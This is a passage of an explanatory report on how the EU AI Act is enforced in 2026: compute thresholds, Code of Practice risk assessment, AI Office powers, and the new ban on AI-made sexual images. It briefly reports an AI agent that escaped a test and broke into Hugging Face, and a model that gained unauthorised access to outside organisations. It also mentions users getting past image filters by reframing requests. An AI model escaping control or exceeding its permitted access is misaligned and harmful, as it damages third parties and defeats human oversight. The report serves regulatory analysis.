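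Compute, the amount of calculation used in training, is a good guide to a model's abilities only if it is their main source. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that recent gains have come mainly from algorithmic progress. He writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Many took "considerably less", according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong.

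The EU threshold is 10²⁵, a tenth of 10²⁶, so these figures do not show that any leading Claude model escapes the EU rules. They are a bigger problem for California's SB 53, which uses 10²⁶. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible, although Anthropic already faces the same threshold in the EU.

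The EU threshold could still miss dangerous models as algorithms improve. Suppose training a model that can run a serious cyberattack takes 10²⁶ operations today, and that number falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, training would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the threshold. After three, it would take about 4 × 10²⁴, and the presumption would no longer apply. The model would be as dangerous as before, and far more companies could afford to train it.

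The Commission could then lower the threshold, which it can do without new legislation, or designate the model individually. But by then other models would probably be much more capable, and the provider could argue that its model no longer matched the most advanced ones and so did not have "high-impact capabilities" as the Act defines them. Because that definition changes as the leading models improve, a model can fall outside it while still being able to do as much damage as before.

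David Sacks objects that the same threshold covers too many companies. He can also be correct, because the threshold could include many harmless models and still miss some dangerous ones.

Developers have also discussed measuring a model's results instead of its compute. Kaplan responds to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would adopt common limits on loss and other measures, and would not cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in algorithms. But it doesn't reflect skills that models learn in the second stage of training, such as writing code and solving scientific problems, so a regulator relying on loss could miss a model that became dangerous during that stage.

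One practical advantage of compute is that a provider can calculate it before training ends. Outsiders usually can't, because developers keep the figures secret for competitive reasons. IT之家 reports that outside estimates for Claude were generally too high. The AI Office does not need such estimates, because a provider's technical documentation must include the compute used.

McCandlish wants regulators to consider a model's actual abilities and the speed of AI research, as well as the size of a single training run. For the EU, this would mean making more frequent use of its power to designate individual models. That takes more work than checking the size of a training run, and it requires enough staff who can test models.

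### The Code of Practice

The Act gives little detail on how to assess a systemic risk. The details are in the Code of Practice, which independent experts prepared and the AI Office published on 10 July 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025). Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025) is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

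These providers must always assess four risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: the model makes it much easier to cause attacks or accidents with such materials, or makes them much more damaging.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure. One way is to find and exploit software flaws automatically.
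- Harmful manipulation: the model enables the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs. It does so by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised messages.

Providers must also look for other systemic risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives examples such as major accidents and harm to democratic processes.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the assessment as a cycle that providers repeat until every risk is acceptable. Together with the rest of the safety chapter, it works roughly like this:

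1. The provider writes a framework that explains how it will assess risks and which levels of risk it will accept.
2. It lists the systemic risks its model may pose and writes scenarios of how each could cause harm.
3. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again.
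5. It reports the results to the AI Office before release, then keeps monitoring the model and reports serious incidents.

Suppose a provider's tests show that its new model can change people's political opinions as effectively as the AI in the British experiments. The provider might consider a scenario in which a foreign government uses the model to talk to millions of voters before an election. It would estimate how many people such a campaign could reach and how long the effect would last. It might then train the model to refuse certain requests, or look for accounts that run thousands of political conversations, and assess the risk again.

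The provider decides what level of risk is acceptable, although the AI Office can challenge its decision. A company could set a lenient level and pass its own test, but it has to write the level down and justify it, which gives the AI Office something specific to dispute. A company accused under Article 5 of releasing a manipulative system that was reasonably likely to cause significant harm need not have written down any estimate of that risk.

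The Code also sets rules on who within a company is responsible for systemic risk, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) discusses. A provider must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking independently that it is effective. The people responsible need enough staff, money, information and computing power. These rules could matter in practice, since a safety team without enough computing power cannot test a large model properly.

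Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign at all. The Act's duties still bind Meta, so it has to show in another way that it meets them.

### What do the model rules add to the bans?

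The ban on manipulation and the Code's "harmful manipulation" cover different things. The ban applies only to techniques that distort someone's decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Code covers how a model could manipulate large populations or powerful people, and a change in their beliefs can be enough to count. A foreign campaign that secretly shifted many people's votes might fall outside the ban because nobody lost money or became ill. The Code would still require the provider to consider such a campaign before releasing the model.

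The reverse is true of smaller cases. A chatbot that flatters one patient into stopping his treatment has not manipulated a large population or a high-stakes decision-maker. Flattery could become a systemic risk if it affected millions of users, but the provider would first have to recognise that it was causing serious harm.

Ordinary phishing, such as the payroll message to Anna, falls outside the definition of cyber offence because it is not a sophisticated attack. A huge campaign of personalised phishing fits the definition of harmful manipulation somewhat better, since it deceives many people. But a systemic risk must also be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and less advanced models can write convincing phishing emails too. The models whose emails fooled more than half of the participants in the 2024 phishing experiment are now far behind the leading ones. A provider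 could therefore reasonably argue that its latest model adds little to what fraudsters can already do.

The assessment isn't required for smaller models unless the Commission designates them. But a phisher can run a smaller model on his own computer, and a start-up can use one to build a manipulative companion app. The ban on manipulation still applies to the start-up's app because it is an AI system, but the model's provider has only the four basic duties.

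There are good reasons to limit the assessment to the largest dangers. If providers had to look for every way their models might hurt one person, they would face the endless list of uses that made the Council's 2022 proposal so hard to apply. Biological weapons also deserve more attention than payroll emails. But the limit leaves a gap, because the model rules make providers assess risks in advance mostly for large-scale harm. Smaller harm is left to the bans, and authorities will usually learn of it only after someone has suffered it.

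### Who enforces what?

National authorities enforce the bans against most companies, but the 2026 amendment made the Commission's AI Office the only authority for certain AI systems, including OpenAI's ChatGPT. The office also supervises all general-purpose models, because *Article 88* of the Act gives the Commission exclusive power over them.

Under the amended Article 75 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office supervises an AI system if the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it. The amendment extended this to companies in the same group, so a firm cannot change its supervisor by having one subsidiary build the model and another build the chatbot. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines designated under the Digital Services Act.

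National authorities still supervise some systems even if one company built both the model and the system. These include AI in regulated products and certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. *Recital 31*, in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, explains that these fields often have specialised supervisors.

The AI Office's exclusive responsibility covers the providers of these systems. It covers deployers only if they are the provider or belong to the same group, and all other deployers remain under national supervision. One case can therefore involve two authorities:

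| Case | Whose conduct is in question? | Who enforces the bans? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT flatters a patient into stopping his treatment | OpenAI | AI Office |
| A debt collector sends false threats written with ChatGPT | The debt collector | National authority |
| The same threats | OpenAI | AI Office |
| A start-up's companion app, built on a GPT model, manipulates lonely users | The start-up | National authority |
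| A landlord rejects tenants because of scores from ChatGPT | The landlord | National authority |
| An EU agency uses a chatbot to score people unfairly | The agency | European Data Protection Supervisor |

The debt collector's case shows the weakness of this arrangement. The national authority can examine the debt collector's files, but OpenAI has the records of how its filters responded. The amendment requires national authorities to cooperate with the AI Office and assist with its inspections. Even so, the national authority and the AI Office might each wait for the other to act, especially if the debt collector and OpenAI blame each other.

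Because a single authority oversees ChatGPT, OpenAI does not have to deal with 27 national interpretations of "manipulative", and the officials who judge the chatbot can draw on colleagues who understand the model. But if the AI Office decides not to pursue a case against OpenAI, no national authority can enforce the Act against the company instead.

### How would a complaint about ChatGPT work?

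The patient could complain directly to the AI Office. According to Latvia's central bank, the office's online complaint tool accepts reports from any person or organisation, with or without a professional connection to the provider. He could write in any official EU language and attach documents, such as the chat logs that show how his plans changed.

He might instead go to an authority in his own country, which could not act against OpenAI itself. If it had good reason to suspect a breach, it could send the AI Office a formal request describing the facts and the rules it thought OpenAI had broken. The AI Office would have to take "utmost account" of the request and, within four months, either announce that it intended to use its powers or explain why it did not.

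The four-month limit covers only that first decision, not the investigation. The request also has to go through the country's single contact point, and most member states were late to name theirs.

The complaint tool is for AI systems, so it suits complaints about ChatGPT's behaviour better than complaints about how OpenAI assessed the GPT model's risks. Companies that build on a model can complain about its provider through a separate channel, described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). People who work with AI providers can use a confidential whistleblower tool. They may be the AI Office's most useful source, since outsiders rarely see a company's internal tests.

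### What can the AI Office do?

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information from model providers and evaluate their models. Stan reported that providers can be fined for refusing a request for information. The Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026).

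If an evaluation reveals a serious problem, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. In extreme cases it can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", a Commission spokesman said on 11 September (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Recalling a model such as GPT would affect every product built on it in the EU, including many that complied with the law, so the Commission would probably try almost everything else first.

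The AI Office has different powers over the systems it supervises, such as ChatGPT. The amendment's *Recital 33* gives it the powers of a national market authority, with more detailed rules on inspections, fines and repeated penalty payments. The Office can also make a company's promises binding. For example, OpenAI might end a case about flattery by promising to retrain ChatGPT and report the results. That would help users sooner than a long dispute over a fine, but it might leave the meaning of the ban unclear. The Office has to notify a country's authority before it blocks a system there.

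When AI is built into a very large platform, the AI Office is meant to start with the risk assessments and audits that the platform already carries out under the Digital Services Act. According to *Recital 32*, officials can use information gathered under either law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. A platform with something to hide has little reason to agree, so officials may have to request the same documents twice.

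A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and the national authorities. The AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### Does it have enough staff?

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, a Commission official told Soares. Of these, 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, said only about 35 worked on enforcement. Stan (2026) gave a similar figure in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

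Reports differ on whether the AI Office will get more staff. McNeil wrote that the EU was adding 38 people to the office. According to Soares, the Commission had only proposed the 38 posts, and they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The amendment's Recital 29 says the Commission should give the office adequate resources, including enough permanent technical experts, but it does not change the budget process.

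Touzet wants the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies that build the most capable models, and suggests starting with risks such as cyberattacks. This is sensible advice for preventing catastrophes, but it could mean that the office has to weigh a complaint about one manipulated ChatGPT user against the risks of rogue agents and biological weapons. National authorities might consider such a complaint more urgent, but they can only ask the office to act.

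Fining American companies is also politically risky. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. SaferAI and other organisations urged the Commission to use its new powers anyway. Touzet expects the first three to six months to "set the tone for years".

### The enforcement record so far

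The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). The requests followed two lines of inquiry. One concerned the safety of the most advanced models, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). The other concerned copyright and transparency, and was aimed especially at companies that had not joined voluntary talks or published summaries of their training content. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

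The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about two incidents from the summer. In July, an AI agent running on OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office sent the requests because it considered the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

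*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the break-ins happened during testing, and the Act exempts most research and testing before release. That argument is weaker for a model already on the EU market, and one of the two OpenAI models involved was the company's flagship. The incidents closely match risks named in the Code, since they involved cyberattacks and models acting outside human control.

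No fine under the model rules is known as of early December 2026. That is not surprising after four months, because the AI Office has to collect evidence and give the company a chance to respond before it can impose one. A request for information does not mean that a company has broken the law.

It is harder to tell how the bans have been enforced, because most cases would start with national authorities. No formal action had been reported by April 2026, but most of the enforcement rules did not yet apply then. National authorities must tell the Commission each year which prohibited practices they found and what they did about them, so a fuller count should eventually exist.

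## How does the 2026 ban on AI-made sexual images reach general-purpose systems?

The bans on AI-made sexual images, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, are the first in Article 5 to set out when the provider of a general-purpose system breaks the law. For the older bans, providers have to rely on the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

### Grok and the gap in the law

In late December 2025, the social platform X added image editing to its chatbot Grok, and users began making sexualised images of real women and girls. *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual 'nudifier apps'* (Heinz and Batista Cabanas, 2026) reports that by early January Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, some of them of children. X then limited the feature to paying subscribers and, in some countries, blocked images of real people in revealing clothing, but users still found prompts that got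 around the restrictions.

Authorities opened investigations into X almost immediately, under the Digital Services Act and the GDPR. But existing EU law dealt with only parts of the problem, according to Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, and Heinz and Batista Cabanas:

- The Digital Services Act makes platforms remove illegal images once they know about them, and the largest platforms must also assess risks in advance. It does not cover an undressing app that isn't part of a platform.
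- The GDPR restricts the use of personal data, including photographs, but its authors did not have fake images in mind.
- A directive on violence against women will require every member state, from 2027, to make it a crime to produce sexual deepfakes and then make them publicly accessible. It targets the people who do this, not the companies that sell the tools.
- The AI Act required a label on deepfakes, which does little for someone whose fake nude is circulating. The Code of Practice let providers of the most capable models decide whether to assess the risk of such images at all.

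The eight original bans in Article 5 did not help either. The ban on manipulation protects people whose decisions an AI system distorts, but altering a woman's photograph does not lead her into a decision. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the amendment, said there was perceived to be a "lacuna in the law".

### From a Spanish proposal to a regulation

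The Commission proposed the 2026 amendment in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act, and its draft contained no new bans. Spain proposed one in the Council. Other governments responded in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). Belgium and Ireland supported the idea, though Belgium did not want it to delay the rest of the law. Slovenia also supported it but warned against duplicating existing rules. Finland opposed adding bans because companies needed to know well before August which rules would apply to them.

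The law then moved quickly:

- 13 March 2026: The Council adopted its position, with bans on both non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material, according to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service.
- 26 March: The European Parliament adopted its own position by 569 votes to 45.
- 7 May: The two institutions reached a deal.
- 16 June: The Parliament approved the final text of the whole amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.
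- 29 June: The Council approved it too, and the institutions signed it on 8 July.

The Parliament's committees left out child sexual abuse material, but the final law includes it. Both sides agreed from the start to exempt systems with adequate safeguards, as Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The Parliament's first version referred to "effective safety measures", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*.

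*AI Omnibus deal*, a statement by the digital rights network EDRi, criticises how legislators passed the new bans. EDRi agrees that the harms are serious, but objects that legislators added the bans to a law about simplification when the AI Act already has a mechanism for reviewing its list of bans. Other practices that EDRi objects to, such as emotion recognition used on migrants, remained legal. A regular review would have compared all of these practices. However, the new bans began to apply less than a year after the Grok affair, while the original Act took more than three years just to enter into force.

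### What the bans cover

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added two points to Article 5(1). Point (ba) concerns realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in a sexually explicit act, without their consent. Consent must be explicit and cover the AI-made material itself. A woman who has published nude photographs of herself has therefore not consented to strangers generating new ones.

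Point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material, for which consent is irrelevant. It exempts people who have a lawful reason under national law, such as police investigating a crime or testers checking whether a system complies with the ban.

Neither point requires proof of harm, which is one of the hardest parts of a manipulation case. An authority does not have to show that the person in the picture lost money, fell ill or even knew about the image.

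The ban on non-consensual images also covers only realistic depictions of a person. The scene need not be realistic, so a fake nude of a politician on the moon would count if the politician looked real, but a cartoon would not. The ban also doesn't cover brightening an existing nude photograph, because Article 5(1b) excludes edits that neither expose more of the person nor change the nature of a sexual act.

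The ban also does not cover pictures that neither reveal intimate parts nor show sexual acts. Seck and Maier pointed out that many of the Grok images showed women in bikinis, so the ban would not necessarily have covered them. In *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, Soares (2026) reports that the researcher Silvia Semenzin raised a similar concern about fake images of Muslim women without their hijabs. Some women experience such images as a serious violation of privacy.

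### When does a provider break the law?

Under Article 5(1a), a provider breaks the law by releasing a system in either of two situations:

1. The system's intended purpose is to make the banned material.
2. The system's design, training or features make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. These must reliably prevent the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct misuse that someone observes or reports.

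The second situation matters most for general-purpose systems. The law does not define "reproducible", but the word presumably excludes an image that nobody can generate again. An authority could test for reproducibility without waiting for a victim. It could enter the same kind of request many times, using photographs of volunteers, and count how often the system produces a sexual image.

Recital 12 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives examples of safeguards at several levels. A provider can clean the training data, train the model to refuse, and filter both users' requests and the finished images. It can also restrict what customers may do, look for signs of abuse, and let people report images.

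According to the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The provider must also account for attempts to bypass them that it could reasonably foresee. The recital is more lenient than Article 5(1a), which requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the material. A provider whose filter occasionally fails would rely on the recital, but recitals are not binding on their own, so a court could apply a stricter standard.

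The recital also states that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate or edit images. An image model may need to be able to depict bodies to make medical illustrations, and photo editing has many ordinary uses. A provider may build a model with both abilities, but without adequate safeguards it may not release a system that readily combines them to undress people.

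Sadia Berdaï, who heads the AI unit at Luxembourg's data protection authority, told Soares that the ban was "not a strict prohibition" and depended on a system's purpose and use. Her description is closer to the text than that of Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, who said that "we are going against the technology itself". But it is incomplete, because a provider can also break the law without intending any harmful use.

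### When does a user break the law?

A deployer breaks this ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the banned material. Someone who bypasses a generator's strong safeguards to make a nude picture of a colleague breaks it, but someone who gets a nude picture by accident does not, nor does someone who makes landscapes with a generator that has no safeguards. The ban on manipulation is stricter for deployers in this respect, because they can break it through the effect of a technique, even if they did not intend that effect.

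The Act exempts purely personal use unless, as the Commission reads it, the use is a crime. Alexandersson (2026) therefore oversimplifies in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, an article on a Swedish digital rights blog, by writing that even private individuals who make such images on their home computers break the ban. For example, the 2027 rules on violence against women require countries to punish a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague only if he makes the picture publicly accessible. If he shows it to nobody and his country's criminal law goes no further, he may not be a deployer under the Act, though the company that supplied the app could still be in breach.

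### An app for undressing people

A company that sells an app for removing clothes from photographs falls under the ban because of the app's intended purpose. Such apps often call themselves "AI art" or entertainment, but that label would hardly help the company if the app had an "undress" button. Even if an authority accepted the label, the ban would still apply because the images would be a foreseeable and reproducible outcome.

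The company could lawfully offer a tool for consensual sexual images. Under Recital 12, a provider of such a tool should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. A checkbox where users promise they have permission would probably not be enough, since anyone can tick it.

Finding the company may be harder than proving that it broke the ban. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, including about one in six of the women, to deepfake pornography, but found fake images of only eight, all women. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" sites, which show a politician's portrait or biography next to a link to an undressing tool.

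A gateway site that only links to someone else's app probably neither releases nor uses an AI system, so Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover these sites too. They found that most of the harm occurs on small sites, many of them abroad. Authorities may have more success with the companies that help people find the apps. According to Alexandersson, the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta what they do to stop undressing apps from spreading.

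National authorities are the main enforcers against nudification apps (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). In June, Berdaï said that Luxembourg's authority could not yet enforce the AI Act because the country had not passed the necessary law. Italy and Denmark were among the few countries that had.

### A general image generator with filters

The ban applies differently to a company that runs a general image generator on its own servers, refuses requests for nude pictures of real people and checks every finished image. Undressing people is a foreseeable use of almost any tool that can edit photographs, even though it is not this generator's purpose. Whether the company breaks the law therefore depends on its safeguards.

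During the negotiations, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argued in *Addition to the AI Act* that nobody can guarantee that users won't get around a safeguard. They wanted the law to spare providers that had taken reasonable precautions, and it now does. But providers also have to correct misuse. Suppose a user gets past a provider's filter by describing the request as costume design, and explains the trick on a forum. If the trick still works three months after someone reported it, the provider will struggle to argue that its safeguards are adequate.

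An image generator cannot detect from a photograph whether the person in it has consented. The simplest solution is to refuse to make any realistic nude image of a real person, but this also stops an adult performer from editing her own pictures. The company could check identity and consent instead, but Seck and Maier warn that such checks threaten people's privacy, especially that of sex workers. Alexandersson expects companies to block too much because the fines are so large. That seems likely, since few general image services depend on customers who want nude pictures.

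### Open weights that someone else adapts

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's help. Suppose a laboratory removes sexual images from an image model's training data and then publishes the weights. A stranger could train the model further on nude photographs and share the result as a small add-on file.

The laboratory is probably not responsible. The bans apply to AI systems, not to models alone, and retraining a model on new pictures looks like a significant technical modification. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann had asked for whoever removes the safeguards to be liable. The laboratory also can't recall downloaded copies, and recital 12 requires only corrections that are reasonable for the way a provider released its system.

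The stranger is clearly a provider if they package the adapted model as a ready-made undressing tool. The law is less clear if they share only the add-on. Alexandersson writes that distributing weights is not obviously covered, but also that sharing an add-on made for undressing people is illegal. An add-on needs a model and other software to make anything, so it is hard to call the add-on alone an AI system. An authority could still argue that the stranger was supplying a banned system in pieces.

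The add-on could also cause trouble for the laboratory. Once it exists, the next user only has to load a file, which takes little skill. The law does not specify whether loading the file counts as a significant modification, or whether the stranger's earlier work on the add-on does.

The laboratory would be in a weaker position if its model readily made nude pictures of real people and its only protection was a filter that users could switch off in a minute. Cleaning the training data is therefore especially useful for open releases, because undoing it takes users more time and skill than switching off a filter.

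### Is "reasonable and adequate" clear enough?

The consultation on the Commission's draft guidelines runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Companies therefore have to comply with the ban for at least five weeks without final guidance.

In March, Seck and Maier objected that the proposals did not specify which safeguards would be enough. They wanted providers to describe how their safeguards worked and how effective they expected them to be, so that independent experts could check these claims. Recital 12 now gives examples and a general test, but Article 5(1a) does not require providers to publish anything.

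A filter that stopped 99% of the images Grok was making at its peak would still have let through about 67 an hour, or 1,600 a day. Whether that "sufficiently" reduces the likelihood of abuse depends on whether an authority looks at the percentage blocked or the number of victims.

Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, told Soares that the cost to companies will be minimal because most AI providers do not want their systems to make these images and already have measures against them. Her reply addresses concerns about cost well, but it leaves unclear whether a provider with a mediocre filter is breaking the law. Grok had restrictions too, but Soares reported in June that it was still generating sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

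The reference to the state of the art offers a better answer. An authority can send the same requests to several leading generators, and a company whose product produces the images far more often than its competitors' products do will struggle to defend its safeguards. The standard also rises as safeguards improve, without a new law. But if the whole industry is careless, the comparison will not reveal it.

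### How do the new bans compare with the older ones?

| | Bans on manipulation and social scoring | Bans of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the rules on safeguards? | In the Commission's non-binding guidelines | In Article 5(1a) |
| When must a general-purpose provider act? | When prohibited behaviour or direct use is reasonably likely | When the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome |
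| What must the safeguards be? | Effective, verifiable, feasible and proportionate | Reasonable and adequate, so that they reliably prevent the material |
| Must someone suffer? | Significant harm for manipulation, bad treatment for social scoring, or a likelihood of either | No |
| Must the deployer intend the result? | Not always | Yes |

A binding test helps authorities because a company can no longer argue that the Commission invented its duty to have safeguards. It also protects careful companies, since the provider of a general image generator can cite the law itself in its defence, whereas a chatbot provider accused of manipulation depends on a court accepting the Commission's reading.

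The new test also makes it clearer that a provider has duties after release, because safeguards can "correct observed or reported misuse" only if somebody keeps operating them. The older bans contain no similar provision.

### Could the same test work for phishing or manipulation?

A filter can usually detect whether a finished picture shows a realistic naked person. It cannot detect whether that person consented, but it does not need to if it blocks all such pictures of real people, which inconveniences relatively few honest users.

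The same approach would not work for the payroll message to Anna. If legislators banned systems that make phishing messages a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, nearly every chatbot would meet that description, because it would write the message each time anyone asked. No safeguard could reliably prevent this without also refusing the real Mark from IT support when he asked for the same message. Courts would have to interpret a "reasonable" safeguard either so loosely that the ban achieved little or so strictly that chatbots stopped writing ordinary business emails.

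A narrower ban could cover messages recognisable as fraud, such as one in which a named bank asks for a customer's PIN. The duty to correct reported misuse would be even more useful, because it doesn't depend on judging a single message. Under the 2025 guidelines, providers should already act on known misuse, but a rule in Article 5 would be easier to enforce.

Some manipulation can also be tested this way. Testers can pose as a patient who wants to stop taking antidepressants and hold a hundred conversations with a chatbot, since a single flattering reply may look harmless. If the chatbot encourages them to stop in forty of these conversations and never mentions the risks, the behaviour is clearly reproducible. An authority could then act before anyone went to hospital, without having to work out what a particular patient would otherwise have decided.

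Legislators could therefore ban specific behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or having a companion character threaten to die if the user leaves. Such a list would always be incomplete. A chatbot that gradually steers a lonely user's vote would remain legal until legislators thought to add that behaviour or a scandal like Grok's prompted them to. This approach would be even less useful for social scoring, because no one can tell from a rating of 3 out of 10 where the data came from or what a landlord will do with it.

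A general ban on manipulative text, with no harm threshold, would also be hard to reconcile with freedom of expression. In recital 14, the European Parliament and Council defend the image bans as "closely tailored". The ban on non-consensual images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, and both bans require only reasonable and adequate safeguards from providers whose systems have other purposes. Manipulation is less clearly bounded, and a ban on everything that resembles it could cover advertising, charity appeals and much political argument.
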